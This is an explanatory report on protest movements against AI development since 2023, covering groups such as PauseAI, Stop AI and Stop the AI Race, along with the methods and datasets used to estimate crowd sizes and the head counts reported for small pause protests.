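# Public protests against AI development since 2023: the main movements, their sizes, and how those sizes were reported

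## The groups, what they want, and the main protests since 2023

Since 2023, people have marched, picketed, sat in office doorways and gone on hunger strike to slow the development of more capable AI or to limit what companies do with the AI they already sell. Many of these protests have taken place in San Francisco and London, where leading developers have offices. The protesters do not form a single movement. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, an October 2026 survey of British campaigners, opens with an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could kill everyone within two years, then covers job losses, the scraping of artists' work without permission and data centres' electricity use.

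### Why protest began in 2023

The San Francisco company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year that the image generators Midjourney and DALL-E 2 became available to the public. All three are generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. Many of the writers and artists who made that work never agreed to its use in training.

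In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than its earlier ones. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no pause followed. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the ethics of AI, and others objected that the letter emphasized a science-fiction scenario over harms AI was already causing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about AI and extinction, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. The protest groups are still divided between these two views.

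The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, went on strike in May 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July. Both unions demanded limits on generative AI, among other things.

### The groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and put his job as a chief executive on hold to do it. He had begun to worry about human extinction after reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and he thought that research on controlling AI was falling behind research on making it more capable. The group wants an international agreement to halt the training of AI systems more powerful than today's. Its proposal includes an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers could train the most powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety, and could release a model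 only if it had no dangerous capabilities. PauseAI calls the halt temporary, but it would last until the conditions were met, which might take a very long time.

PauseAI's tactics are conventional. Its members hold placards and give speeches outside company offices and government summits. The group called its first protest for 23 May 2023, at Microsoft's office in Brussels, to demand a summit on pausing AI. Members went to Bletchley Park in November 2023 for the first AI Safety Summit, and to OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024, partly because the company had dropped its ban on military uses. In May 2024 they protested in several countries on the same day, ahead of the next summit, in Seoul.

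National chapters now organise much of the activity. In Britain the first protest, outside the London office of the AI company Google DeepMind, also dates from 2023. Alistair Stewart organised it and Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, joined him, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). The UK chapter asks the British government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. It protested at Downing Street in September 2026, days after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. The French chapter, Pause IA, wants a treaty to stop the race between developers, and called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy to the Chinese one. *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) described the route beforehand. Australia also has a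 chapter. By 2026 the chief executive of the global organisation was Maxime Fournes, according to Dazed.

Stop AI is smaller and more confrontational. Sam Kirchner and other activists founded the Oakland-based group in 2024. They want governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The group practises civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence. When it announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024, it argued that a small number of people could stop AGI quite easily by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. But one of its organisers thought that, while a blockade could be a nuisance to OpenAI and attract attention, stopping development would take many other communities acting together. Police have arrested members for blocking OpenAI's doors, and some have stood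 trial.

Stop AI is committed to nonviolence, but in late 2025 one of its leaders accused another, Kirchner, of punching him in a dispute over the organisation. The group expelled Kirchner, who disappeared days later. Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place.

Michaël Trazzi, an AI safety campaigner who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025, leads Stop the AI Race. Its first large march, on 21 March 2026, went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, said the march was held then because Anthropic had just removed a commitment to pause from its responsible scaling policy, the company's own safety rules. On its event page, the group demanded only that the head of each company publicly commit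 to pausing development of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time, if every other major lab does the same.

Chief executives usually answer calls for a pause by saying that rivals would carry on, and a promise that binds no company until every company has made it removes that excuse. Companies also give up very little by making it. They could all promise and still go on training for years if none of them trusted the others to keep their word, which is presumably why Stop The AI Race (2026) also wanted independent auditors to check compliance. At the march, Trazzi told Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, that agreement among the companies would make a pause enforceable. PauseAI starts with governments and a treaty rather than with the companies, though its members also joined the march.

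Earlier that month, QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI and its chatbot, had protested outside the company's headquarters. OpenAI was facing a backlash over military AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported chants against a "robot war" and a surveillance state, and called the backlash's politics "still half-formed". Futurism's *Against the Machine* reported complaints at QuitGPT's protest ranging from lost jobs to environmental damage.

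Pull the Plug, a British group, focuses mainly on AI's present harms. It does not name its founders, describing them only as "a small group of ordinary people". Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, the taking of copyrighted work, pressure on public services and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. The group believes these harms fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. It wants regulation and democratic control of AI, rather than decisions made by ministers and technology companies alone. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* also lists local meetings, placard-making evenings and, after the march of 5 December 2026, a "people's assembly" to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on AI. According to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, the climate group Extinction Rebellion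 organised the march with Pull the Plug.

The newest of the large groups is Irreplaceable, which launched in the United States in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported that its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. Irreplaceable calls for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", meaning public control over where AI is used, an economy not built around AI companies, and a ban on systems that could threaten humanity's existence. For its walkout on 20 October 2026, it shortened this to "Freeze AI Now", a slogan that echoes the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. The partners listed in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group; National Nurses United, a union; and Stop the AI Race.

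"Now" needs some qualification, because Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* proposes federal law, with coalition-building in 2027, pressure on candidates in the 2028 elections and binding rules by 1 January 2030. On that timetable, companies could keep training new models for another three years.

Creative unions, including the two that struck in 2023, use contracts, pickets and rallies to limit how employers and AI companies use their members' work, voices and likenesses. Residents' groups oppose particular data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, usually over electricity bills, water or land.

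### Four aims that reports often merge

The protests that headlines tend to call "anti-AI" have at least four aims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

A pause on frontier models would stop companies from training successors to today's best systems. Products already on sale would stay available, so a pause would not directly help an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator.

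Stop AI wants a ban on AGI rather than a pause because it thinks nobody could ever show that such a system is safe. PauseAI's conditions make sense only if someone could, at least in principle. Stop AI argues that because extinction is irreversible, the people building AGI must prove that it is safe, and that no experiment can prove a system smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. If Stop AI is right, a pause that lasts until developers prove safety should never end, so in practice it would amount to a ban. PauseAI supporters who expect the science to catch up would disagree.

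IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes artists organising over copyright, jobs and creative control. Protecting creative work and jobs depends on copyright, consent and employment contracts, so a union could win all of these protections while frontier training continued unchanged.

Stopping data centres is the most local of the four aims. Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026) calls it the loudest and says it is often taken to represent resistance to AI as a whole. *Think people hate AI now?* (Jackson, Ford and Irwin, 2026) summarises a weeks-long argument over whether the hostility comes from environmental worry, distrust of big technology companies or the data centres themselves. The aim partly overlaps with that of the pause campaign, because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing, and enough refused planning applications would slow that training.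 But residents who would be content to have a data centre built two counties away do not want a pause.

The March 2026 protests over military AI and surveillance fit none of the four categories, and Pull the Plug's demand for democratic control overlaps with several.

Different demands are mixed at the protests themselves as well as in headlines. At Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally, which asked for a freeze on AI development, KQED saw signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". In a post about a later Stop the AI Race protest, Trazzi quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated that about half the participants were from the AI safety world and half were from "random anti-data-center-type groups", and thought this was more or less unavoidable. Other people come for only one demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote that he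 joined the San Francisco march of 11 July 2026 because he admired the conditional pause, and would have stayed at home had the theme been a diffuse "AI BAD". The total attendance at a coalition march, one that several groups with different demands call together, therefore cannot be credited to any one of those demands.

### What counts as a protest

In this report, a protest means people gathering in a public place to press a demand. Marches, rallies, picket lines and blockades count, as does a hunger strike outside a company's offices, even if very few people take part. The 2023 open letter does not count, regardless of how many people signed it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) does not count either, although its signatories include SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI, which have both also held street protests.

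If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* is collecting pledges to join a march that has no date yet. The organisers intend to give at least a month's notice once they have 100,000 pledges. The number of pledges is easy to confuse with turnout, which can't be counted until the march takes place.

The main protests appear below in date order. The dates given for the October 2024 sit-in and the Paris march are those the organisers announced beforehand. Residents' campaigns against data centres are not included because they are many local disputes with no central event.

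| Date | Place | Organiser | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 2023 | Los Angeles, New York and other US cities | Writers Guild of America; SAG-AFTRA | Strike pickets, with AI one issue among several |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft office, Brussels | PauseAI | Rally |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park, England | PauseAI | Rally at AI Safety Summit |
| February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | PauseAI | Rally |
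| 13 May 2024 | Several countries, including the US, UK, Germany and Brazil | PauseAI | Same-day rallies |
| 21 October 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Stop AI | Sit-in |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Guido Reichstadter; Michaël Trazzi | Hunger strikes |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Coalition march |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT | Rally |
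| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Coalition march |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | March |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | Rally |
| 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Rally |
| 20 October 2026 | US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | Walkout |
| 14 November 2026 | Paris | Pause IA | March |
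| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | Rally |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Coalition march |

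## How crowds are counted, and who has counted AI protests

Marches are not ticketed, so anyone who wants to know the size of one has to count people as they pass or estimate the number from the space they fill. Watson and Yip (2011), in *How many were there when it mattered?*, write that published figures vary so much because crowds are hard to count and the people who publish the figures often have strong motives to misstate them. A large turnout helps organisers recruit and bargain, so their opponents would rather it looked small.

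The source of a crowd figure matters. An organiser's figure comes from a group that called the protest. An eyewitness estimate is one that a reporter, marcher or passer-by made by eye, without stating a method. An independent estimate comes from someone who had no part in the protest and used a method that others can check.

### Counting people as they pass

The most direct method is to stand where the street narrows and count everyone who walks by. One person with a hand-held clicker can do this for a march of a few hundred. On a very large march people go by too fast, so observers count for, say, one minute in every five and scale the result up.

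Even a perfect count at one spot misses people who went home before reaching it and people who joined further on. Watson and Yip describe two corrections that researchers have tried on Hong Kong's annual 1 July march. In one, researchers phone a random sample of residents afterwards and ask those who marched whether they passed the counting point. If 80% did, the researchers divide the count by 0.8. This takes many calls, because even a big march involves a small share of a city's residents. People may also not want to tell a stranger they marched.

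The other correction uses two counting points, A and B, some distance apart, with B near the end of the route. An interviewer at B asks a sample of marchers whether they joined before A. The total is then

N = N_A + N_B × (1 − q)

where N_A and N_B are the two counts and q is the share of people at B who had already passed A. To take invented numbers, suppose 800 people pass A, 700 pass B, and 80 of the 100 marchers interviewed at B had also passed A. The estimate is 800 + 700 × 0.2, or 940. Interviewing only 100 people gives q a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of 4 percentage points, which is worth about 28 marchers. The formula still leaves out anyone who joined after A and left before B.

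On the 2006 Hong Kong march, this method had a standard error of 2% of the estimate. Two people with clickers and one with a clipboard could use it to count a march of the size in the example.

### Peak and cumulative attendance

Peak attendance is the largest number of people present at one moment. Cumulative attendance is the total number of people who took part at any time. The two are nearly the same at a short rally in one place, but they can differ widely on a march.

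The San Francisco march of 21 March 2026 stopped at three companies' offices, which gave people obvious places to join and leave. Suppose 300 people start a march, 100 go home after the first stop, and 150 more arrive at the second. Cumulative attendance is 450 and peak attendance is 350, but a photographer who worked only between those stops would have seen 200 people. A report could honestly give any of these figures.

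Counting people as they pass fixed points gives a figure close to cumulative attendance. A photograph, or an estimate of how much street the crowd fills, gives peak attendance at best, and only if it is made when the crowd is largest. So an organiser who adds up everyone who came and a reporter who looks around once may report different numbers without either of them exaggerating.

### Area times density

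The usual way to estimate the size of a stationary crowd is to multiply the area it covers by the number of people per square metre. Watson and Yip trace this method to Jacobs, who in 1967 estimated the size of student crowds in Berkeley. The plaza where they gathered had a grid marked on it, so Jacobs could count the occupied squares and estimate how many students stood in an average one. Jacobs's densities are still used: about one person per square metre in a loose crowd, two in a solid crowd and four in a very dense one.

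The result depends heavily on which density the estimator picks. For example, a column of marchers 100 metres long and 6 metres wide covers 600 square metres. It holds 300 people at one person per two square metres and 600 at one per square metre, and someone walking inside it would have trouble telling which density was right. Jacobs's value for a solid crowd would give 1,200, though few marches are that tight while moving.

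If the errors in area and density are independent, they combine as

(error in N)² = (error in area)² + (error in density)²

with each error expressed as a share of the quantity itself. An error of 10% in each gives about 14% in the total. With a moderately good photograph, Watson and Yip put the standard error of the whole estimate at around 10%. They add that for two estimates to differ by a factor of two and still be compatible, the error would have to be about 20%, which is at the upper end of what they would expect.

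Two careful counts of a standing crowd are unlikely to differ by much more than a factor of two. This gives a rough test for rival figures, including those for the London march of 28 February 2026, though the test is weaker for marches because the two sides may have counted at different moments.

Publishing the area of a site also lets other people check claims about the size of a crowd. At a Hong Kong vigil in 2011 for the victims of the 1989 crackdown in Beijing, organisers estimated 150,000 people and the police 77,000. Reuters and the BBC used the organisers' figure. The site covers 42,000 square metres, so 150,000 people would have needed a density close to four per square metre across all of it. Watson and Yip judged the actual density at slightly under two, which puts the crowd near the police figure.

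The method works less well for marches, because their area and density keep changing. A march may be dense at the front and straggling at the back, then bunch up again for the speeches. An estimator who measures the density at the front and applies it to the full length will greatly overestimate the crowd. To show how widely estimates can differ, Watson and Yip cite a London anti-war march in February 2007, for which organisers claimed 60,000 people and the police 10,000.

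### Counting from photographs

A photograph taken from above shows the crowd at one moment and lets several people check the same evidence. If the crowd is only a few hundred people, someone can mark every head. For larger crowds, counters usually lay a grid over the picture, count the heads in a sample of squares, and scale up. Dividing the picture into dense, medium and sparse zones first makes the estimate more accurate. Photographs miss people hidden by trees, buildings or darkness, and anyone outside the frame.

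Even with photographs, crowd estimates can differ widely. Unofficial government estimates put the crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration at 1.8 million, based on satellite images, balloon photographs and people on the ground. According to Watson and Yip, others who used the same images estimated close to 1 million.

Software can now find heads in images, and researchers check its results against human counts. In *Transferable Crowd Counting and Localization*, Perko used 16 images in which people had marked about 32,000 heads. This method treats the human count as correct, although people also miscount. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of a Computer-Vision Based Crowd Monitoring System*, a study of one commercial system, instead used the differences between human and machine counts to estimate the error of each, which seems a fairer test of the software.

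Judging by eye is worse than any of these methods. Full Fact's *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?* explains that people are good at comparing, such as seeing which supermarket queue is longest, but extremely poor at grasping large numbers. A reporter can probably be trusted to say that this year's march was bigger than last year's, if the difference was large, but the same reporter's estimate of "about 500" is much less reliable.

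### What the police publish

Police are the most obvious source of crowd figures other than the organisers. They estimate crowds in order to manage them, and Watson and Yip think this should keep politics out of the number, although the public often doubts it. Watson and Yip's own estimates for Hong Kong were closer to the police figures than to the organisers' figures, which were usually two to three times as high as those of the police. This evidence covers one series of marches in one city, so it does not establish that police elsewhere are equally accurate.

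Some police forces have stopped publishing crowd figures. The US Park Police stopped after a dispute over the size of the Million Man March in Washington in October 1995. Organisers claimed 1.5 to 2 million people, the Park Police estimated 400,000, and a Boston University team put the crowd at 870,000, give or take about 25%. The dispute led to a threat of legal action against the National Park Service.

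In London, the Metropolitan Police publish estimates for at least some very large marches. Full Fact reports that they estimated 300,000 people at a pro-Palestine march in November 2023, while the organisers estimated 800,000. The police may not produce a figure for every march of a few hundred people. It is also unclear whether the San Francisco Police Department routinely publishes crowd figures, though many AI protests take place in the city.

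### How the event datasets record size

Researchers also compile event datasets, which list protests with the date, place, cause and reported size of each. The compilers were not at the protests and take the sizes mostly from press reports and social media, so even a dataset compiled independently of the organisers can contain many numbers that came from them.

The main American dataset is the Crowd Counting Consortium, a joint project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut. According to Harvard Kennedy School's *Crowd Counting Consortium*, it began when the political scientists Jeremy Pressman and Erica Chenoweth tried to estimate turnout at the Women's March of January 2017. It covers only the United States and includes protests of any size, even by one person. Its coders find events through a web crawler, activists' social media accounts, news searches and submissions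 from the public. The crawler's code came from an earlier project, Count Love. *Counting Protests in News Articles* (Leung and Perkins, 2021) describes how Count Love collected data on 42,347 protests from 138,826 articles, but those data end in January 2021, before the AI protests began.

Crowd Counting Consortium's *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* explain what coders do with vague or conflicting reports. They copy the original wording into one field, then enter a low and a high number in two others. Where a report uses only a vague plural, they assume the smallest number it could mean:

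| Wording in the report | Number the coder enters |
|---|---|
| "dozens" | 24 |
| "hundreds" | 200 |
| "a few hundred" or "several hundred" | 300 |
| "thousands" | 2,000 |
| No size in any source, and no usable images or other evidence | Left blank |

If sources disagree, coders keep every figure and enter the lowest and highest in the two number fields. If a single source gives several figures, they keep only the largest, which favours peak attendance. They ignore predicted turnout. If no report gives a size, they may count heads in a photograph, unless the crowd runs to thousands. If there are no useful photographs either, they can use the number of people a Facebook event page lists as having attended.

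These rules make the data consistent, but they can change the numbers considerably. The project records a march of 900 as 200 if every newspaper described it as "hundreds", and it enters an organiser's inflated figure in full in the high field. According to Harvard Magazine, the project's own estimates usually average the highest and lowest reports. The magazine quotes Jay Ulfelder, of the project, as saying that the project does not try to be the final arbiter.

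Averaging conflicting reports can produce a crowd size that no outlet reported. One example is Ireland's first national protest against data centres, a march in Dublin in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Backlash Spreads Across Europe With Data Center Protests* (2026) gave the turnout as about 2,000, citing the broadcaster RTE. Xinhua's *World Insights* (2026) reported "hundreds", citing The Irish Times. The consortium does not cover Ireland, but its rules would give a low figure of 200, a high figure of 2,000 and an average of 1,100.

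Many events in the Crowd Counting Consortium's data have no recorded size, so a 2025 Waging Nonviolence analysis of the data based its participation figures only on records with a verified count. There is some evidence that reported sizes are still useful in aggregate. The consortium's list of studies that use its data includes *News and Geolocated Social Media Accurately Measure Protest Size Variation* (Sobolev and colleagues, 2020). As the word "variation" suggests, press reports may be good enough to show which protests were bigger even if many of the individual figures are wrong.

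ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), a nonprofit that logs political violence and protest worldwide, trusts reported sizes even less. Explaining why it had no numerical crowd-size variable, ACLED (2023) said that organisers may inflate turnout and opponents may play it down. For years it copied the source's wording or entered "no report". Since 20 July 2026, it has used a language model to sort events into five size bands based on the notes for each event, covering all events since the start of 2019 (ACLED, 2026).

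| Size of crowd | ACLED's label |
|---|---|
| Up to 19 | Very small |
| 20–99 | Small |
| 100–999 | Medium |
| 1,000–9,999 | Large |
| 10,000 and above | Massive |

ACLED reports that the model is 98% accurate, but the model uses only the notes, so this figure measures only how accurately it interprets them. If the source got the crowd size wrong, the label will be wrong too. For example, the Dublin march would be labelled "large" using RTE's figure and "medium" using The Irish Times's.

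ACLED's new labels cover wide ranges, so a march that grew from 150 people to 900 would stay "medium" throughout. When a source gives no size, ACLED labels the event "small" by default because it thinks that is the most likely size. A protest by six people would therefore be recorded as a crowd of 20 to 99 if no source gave its size. ACLED recommends the labels for analysing large numbers of events and the notes for looking at a single protest.

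### AI protests in the datasets

Most American AI protests since 2023 should meet the Crowd Counting Consortium's criteria, which explicitly include crowds outside corporate headquarters and also cover sit-ins. Its coders may have missed some, however, because the only record of a ten-person picket may be the organisers' own posts.

The consortium stopped recording labour strikes and pickets after April 2023, and the Hollywood writers walked out in May. A researcher who used its data to track American protest over AI would miss the picket lines of that year's two big strikes.

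The consortium assigns issue tags, such as racism or education, by searching each event's summary for keywords. A researcher could look for the remaining AI protests by searching the summaries directly, whether or not one of the few dozen tags covers AI. But there appears to be no published total. The analyses that Harvard Kennedy School features on the project's page are about Donald Trump, Gaza and election rallies.

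Anyone compiling a total would also have to decide how to count protests that last several days. Under the 2021–2024 guidelines, coders create a new record for each day of such a protest, so a lone hunger striker who sat outside an office for three weeks would count as 21 events, while a march of a thousand people would count as one.

ACLED has published one relevant total, which covers protests against data centres. In its *United States and Canada Overview* (May 2026), ACLED counted close to 75 US demonstrations against data-centre construction so far that year, more than 40% of them in April. At least about 30 therefore took place in April, which is about 4% of the 789 US demonstrations of all kinds that ACLED recorded that month and roughly as many as it recorded against Trump. ACLED examined data-centre protests again before the November midterm elections.

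This is good evidence that the protests had become frequent. It doesn't show how many people took part, because a dozen residents outside a county office and a thousand in a city square each count as one demonstration. It also leaves out marches for a pause on AI development, and ACLED doesn't seem to have published a comparable total for those. ACLED's *Tags in the Data* says that staff can introduce a tag for a particular theme, as they did with "count every vote" for the 2020 US election demonstrations. Without a tag for AI, a user has to search the event notes.

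### Academic catalogues of resistance to AI

Scholars who study opposition to AI have mostly examined questions other than crowd size. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, earlier academic studies and the news, found 87 candidates, and screened out those with no concrete action or no identifiable target. They stopped adding cases when further ones taught them nothing more about how such disputes unfold.

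The cases include the Hollywood strikes, a hunger strike against Anthropic and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but none of the pause marches. Most concern other issues, such as a British algorithm that graded school-leavers or police use of facial recognition.

For each case, Pi and colleagues recorded who complained, about what, in what form, for how long and with what result. Their coding scheme has no field for the number of people involved, so a handful of hunger strikers and two national unions on strike each count as one case. That suits a study of how institutions respond to pressure. For example, they coded both the hunger strike and the open letter as having a "symbolic or no" response and outcome. But they chose cases for depth and variety, so the list cannot show how common AI protests are or how large they are.

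### Has anyone counted an AI march methodically?

No AI march has a well-known independent size estimate, meaning one by an outsider who published either the point where they counted marchers or the crowd area and density they used. The event datasets would not supply one even if they listed every protest, because they take their sizes from other people's reports. A bystander may still have counted a march properly and posted the result somewhere obscure.

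The obstacle can hardly be technical, since a clear photograph or one person with a clicker would be enough to count a crowd the size of the illustrative column above to within a few per cent. The consortium also has a public form for submitting protests, on which Harvard Kennedy School invites people to describe how onlookers counted the crowd, whether from sign-in sheets, the number of flyers they handed out or photographs.

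## Head counts at small pause protests, 2023 to 2025

A reporter and an organiser can each count five or even fifty people one by one, so their figures for protests this small should agree. Of the eight protests described here, only the two outside Google DeepMind have a figure from each side. Those figures roughly agree, though for one of the protests the organiser's figure is second-hand.

### The first protests, May 2023

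On 23 May 2023, five PauseAI members protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, where the company was hosting an event on AI, according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023). In its call for the protest, PauseAI (2023) said it had picked Microsoft because of the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. The group wanted a summit on AI's risks, and it wanted governments to pause AI development until they were prepared. PauseAI does not seem to have published its own head count.

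The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at University College London in a 985-seat hall. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, saw "a half-dozen young men" holding signs beside the queue. Vincent (2023), in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, saw "a handful of protesters". The two eyewitness estimates are consistent. The protesters wanted OpenAI to give up on AGI, and they wanted a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", meaning found a way to stop a future superintelligent system from harming people.

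It is less clear whose protest this was. Alistair Stewart, who helped to organise it, told Kahn that his group was not affiliated with PauseAI, and PauseAI lists the event among its past protests as "not officially PauseAI". But Stewart had organised PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind, a few days earlier.

Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK, told Foot in 2026 that at that protest "there were just the two of us". *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*, by Valentine Jones, says they set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* also describes a two-man protest. All three reporters write for the same group of local newspapers, so these aren't three independent counts. Miller was also describing the movement's rapid growth, which looks more impressive if the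 first protest was tiny. Still, two people are easy to count, and the papers had covered the protest at the time.

However, more than two people may have attended in total. PauseAI dates the protest to 19–22 May, and its supporters had planned sessions outside DeepMind on the Friday and the Monday. If someone else came only on the second day, both Miller and the newspapers could be right about the first day. By these dates, the London protest began before the one in Brussels, as did a PauseAI protest at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May.

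### Meta, Bletchley Park and OpenAI

On 29 September 2023, Holly Elmore led a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco. Meta had released the weights of its Llama language models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model. In her call for the protest, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) argued that anyone with the weights could remove the safety measures and that Meta could never take the weights back. She asked Meta to stop releasing them. PauseAI does not count this as one of its official protests.

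Three published accounts of the 2023 protest against Meta give no head count. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reproduced the organisers' notice before the event. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI*, an extract from a report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, mentions that protesters gathered, then turns to the argument over open models. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, called the protest "vital" in its newsletter.

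Another problem with counting a protest like this is that even a perfect head count can include people who do not want a pause. At least three people replied to Elmore's post that they planned to go. One of them, Matthew Barnett, was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development at that point but objected to Meta's releases. Another was unsure whether the protest would do more good than harm.

The next protest was at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) urged policymakers and delegates to ban the creation of superintelligent AI immediately, and elsewhere on the same page it called for an indefinite pause on frontier research. It gave no attendance figure. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* mentions "a small group of protesters". In *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, Rowley (2023)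 interviewed one protester and quoted a placard, but gave a number only for the police, reporting "tens" of them on bikes, horses and foot.

On 12 February 2024 PauseAI and a group called No AGI protested at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They wanted the company to end its work with the US military and wanted outside regulation of AI, though their main worry was AGI. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* put the crowd at "dozens". There is no obvious organiser's figure to compare this with, and "dozens" could mean 24 people or 60. The article's photograph can't be used to check the count, because its caption says, in German, that it shows a different protest.

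### London in 2025

PauseAI's London protest of 9 February 2025 was part of an international round of protests before an AI summit in Paris, where the group wanted leaders to agree a treaty to pause AI. Valentine Jones reported "around 20 members" in Parliament Square. PauseAI UK treats this as one of its weaker turnouts, which seems consistent with Jones's figure.

The protest outside Google DeepMind on 30 June 2025 was considerably larger, and it is the only small protest with a real discrepancy in its reported size. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to test its models rigorously and be open about the results, including any government involvement. On the event page, PauseAI (2025) complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the promised report. Its immediate demands were narrow. It asked DeepMind to define "deployment" as the point when the public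 can use a model, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. The "ultimate goal" was a moratorium on frontier AI.

PauseAI expected more than 100 people at its June protest outside Google, according to Foot's *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. The event page now reads "128 Went", which is the number of sign-ups, not a head count. Afterwards PauseAI (2025) called the protest its biggest yet but gave no figure. Loubser described the protesters' mock trial of Google but did not estimate the crowd. She wrote that "hundreds more" had joined the campaign's calls since 2023, which refers to supporters of the campaign, not turnout at the protest. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a 2026 article about a later and bigger march, described the June crowd as "just a few dozen people".

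Many of those people were not Londoners. PauseAI had held its first conference in the city that weekend, and PauseAI UK told applicants in *PauseCon London 2025* (2025) that, with so many supporters in one place, the organisers would hold their "biggest ever protest". They offered accommodation for up to 50. One man Loubser interviewed had flown in from Philadelphia.

### PauseAI UK's own series

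*One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, June 2026) charts attendance at the chapter's protests and claims that turnout had doubled about every seven months. A commenter who had looked at the data quickly thought the growth was less steady, with turnout the same in November 2023 and May 2024, surprisingly low in February 2025, and perhaps 75 in June 2025, when more than 100 people had signed up.

A few lines later, the same commenter listed the number of people who had come specifically to ask for a pause as roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150. The 150 is half of Miller's count of 300 for the February 2026 march, because Pull the Plug had supplied about half the marchers. But Pull the Plug had nothing to do with the earlier protests, so June 2025 appears to have two different turnout figures, 75 and 40.

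The commenter most likely halved every number on the chart, not just the last. Half of 75 is about 40, and each 20 would be half of 40. The chart's values would then be about 40 for November 2023, 40 for May 2024 and 75 for June 2025.

Other evidence fits the higher numbers better than the lower ones. Miller wrote that until about June 2025 the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people, which would be a strange way to describe a record of 20 but a natural one for 40. The February 2025 protest in Parliament Square drew about 20 people, and it could hardly have stood out as low if the two protests before it had also drawn 20.

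The registration figures also favour 75 over 40. The conference page lists 96 registrations, and Miller reports around 60 volunteers there, or about 62%. The protest had 128 registrations, so a turnout of 75 would be 59%, while 40 would be 31%. A turnout of 40 would also mean that at least a third of the people at the conference skipped the protest it was leading up to, even if nobody else came. Transformer's "few dozen" does fit 40 better, but 75 is only a little over six dozen, and the writer was contrasting the protest with a much bigger crowd.

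The head counts were probably 40, 40, 20 and 75, in that order. This series relies on someone else's reading of a chart and a guess about how that person calculated a total, and the table keeps the lower values as alternatives. Miller called the comments "basically valid" and did not choose between the two sets. He also said that all the figures are rough and tend to be peak attendance, though that should make little difference for a rally in one place.

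| Date | Place | Occasion | PauseAI UK's side | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
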